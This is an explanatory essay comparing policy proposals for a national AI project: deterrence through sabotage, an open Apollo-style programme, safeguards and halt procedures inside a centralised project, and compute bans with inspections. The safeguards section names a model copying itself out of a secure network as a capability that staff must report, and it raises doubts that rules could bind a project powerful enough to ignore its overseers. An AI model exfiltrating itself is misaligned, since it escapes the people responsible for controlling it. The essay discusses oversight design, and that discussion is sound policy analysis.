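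Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that a state trying to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, first by spying and cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. They called this threat "mutual assured AI malfunction" and thought it could deter every side from trying. In their view, a Manhattan Project for AI would reveal such an attempt and give rivals an obvious target.

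Deterrence of this kind requires each state to judge correctly how close the others are to building advanced AI. A government that overestimated a rival's progress might start a war over a project years from success, while one that underestimated it might do nothing.

Harris and Harris accept that sabotage is likely, but they want a national project to run offensive operations against foreign AI efforts from its first day. They admit that this could escalate, but argue that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke the same response. That may be true at the end of the race, but a project that attacked China's laboratories from the start would give China a reason to act much earlier.

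### An open programme on the model of Apollo

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes a large national effort without the secrecy, modelled on the Apollo programme. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of American economic output a year, equivalent to roughly $100 billion today. But Apollo was public and run by civilians, and it developed technology that companies could use too.

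An Apollo for AI would pay for education, help small businesses adopt the technology and expand the electricity supply. It would also fund safety research and technical approaches that companies neglect. It would still protect the most expensive models from theft. Chessen and Martell think the underlying knowledge has already spread too far to keep secret, and that the country that uses AI most widely will gain more than the one that invents it. They warn that secrecy would damage public trust, as the association with weapons damaged trust in nuclear power.

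This argument depends on what kind of technology advanced AI turns out to be. Every modern army needs electricity, yet governments protect their weapons without owning every power station, because the sensitive knowledge lies in the last few steps of making them. If AI is similar, a state can keep its military data and applications secret and leave the general models to companies, much as the United States does now. If a superintelligent model could design weapons and plan a war largely by itself, the general model would be the sensitive part, and an open programme would be much riskier.

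### Safeguards inside a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise AI and asks how to make a centralised project safer. The project would list in advance the capabilities that staff must report, such as a model's ability to copy itself out of a secure network. Staff would also report at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and each time the project scaled up its training by a set amount.

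The warning would go at once to the project's leaders, its auditors and a separate team that estimates the risk of catastrophe. The emergency channel would resemble CRITIC, a system for sending urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

Either the technical staff or the leaders could then halt the work. To continue, the project would have to make a positive case that this was safe. A board of technical experts would decide, and Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding. A researcher who thought the board was about to make a mistake could use a dissent channel, in which a representative would argue the case without naming the researcher.

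Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a group to monitor foreign AI projects and plan for crises, including the theft of model weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another group would develop ways to verify compliance with international limits on AI. The board would decide how much of its research the project could leave to AI systems.

Such rules could replace some of the scrutiny that competing companies provide, and a law would be harder to ignore than a company's promise. But Forethought doubts that written rules would bind a project once it was powerful enough to disregard its overseers. Members of Congress would also depend on the project for most of their information about it. Several safeguards, including mandatory reports and protected dissent, would also work in private companies, where journalists and rivals could help check them.

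### Whether governments could still stop later

Hastings-Woodhouse wants any government project to keep the option of abandoning its goal if the technology proves too dangerous. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments may be losing that option. His 2026 paper considers an agreement that would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing. States would gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and let each other check for cheating.

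Secret state projects would make such an agreement harder to reach. A government might refuse to let inspectors into a military data centre, and its rivals would have to assume the worst about what was inside. Even a country with no secret programme would have to prove it had none. Barnett also fears that states expecting a ban would stockpile chips beforehand.

Delay makes the problem worse because better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, the slower rate would cut that to about 11,000 in two years, and the faster rate to about 28. Inspectors could easily miss 28 chips but could hardly miss 11,000. Running such a model also takes far fewer chips than training it.

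A single project might make American AI development easier to stop, since a president could do it with one order instead of regulating several companies. But the government could gain much of that control without a merger. Barnett recommends tracking chips, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities and perhaps placing permanent inspectors inside them. He concedes that nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late to act, and argues that this is a reason to act early. Others could use the same uncertainty to argue for waiting, since early controls also have drawbacks.

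Countries have let rivals inspect secret sites before. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive checks on their nuclear forces, despite deep distrust. Satellite images and records of electricity use and chip sales could reveal a large data centre without anyone going inside. But they could not show what its computers were doing, and an inspector with enough access to find out might also learn some of the project's secrets.
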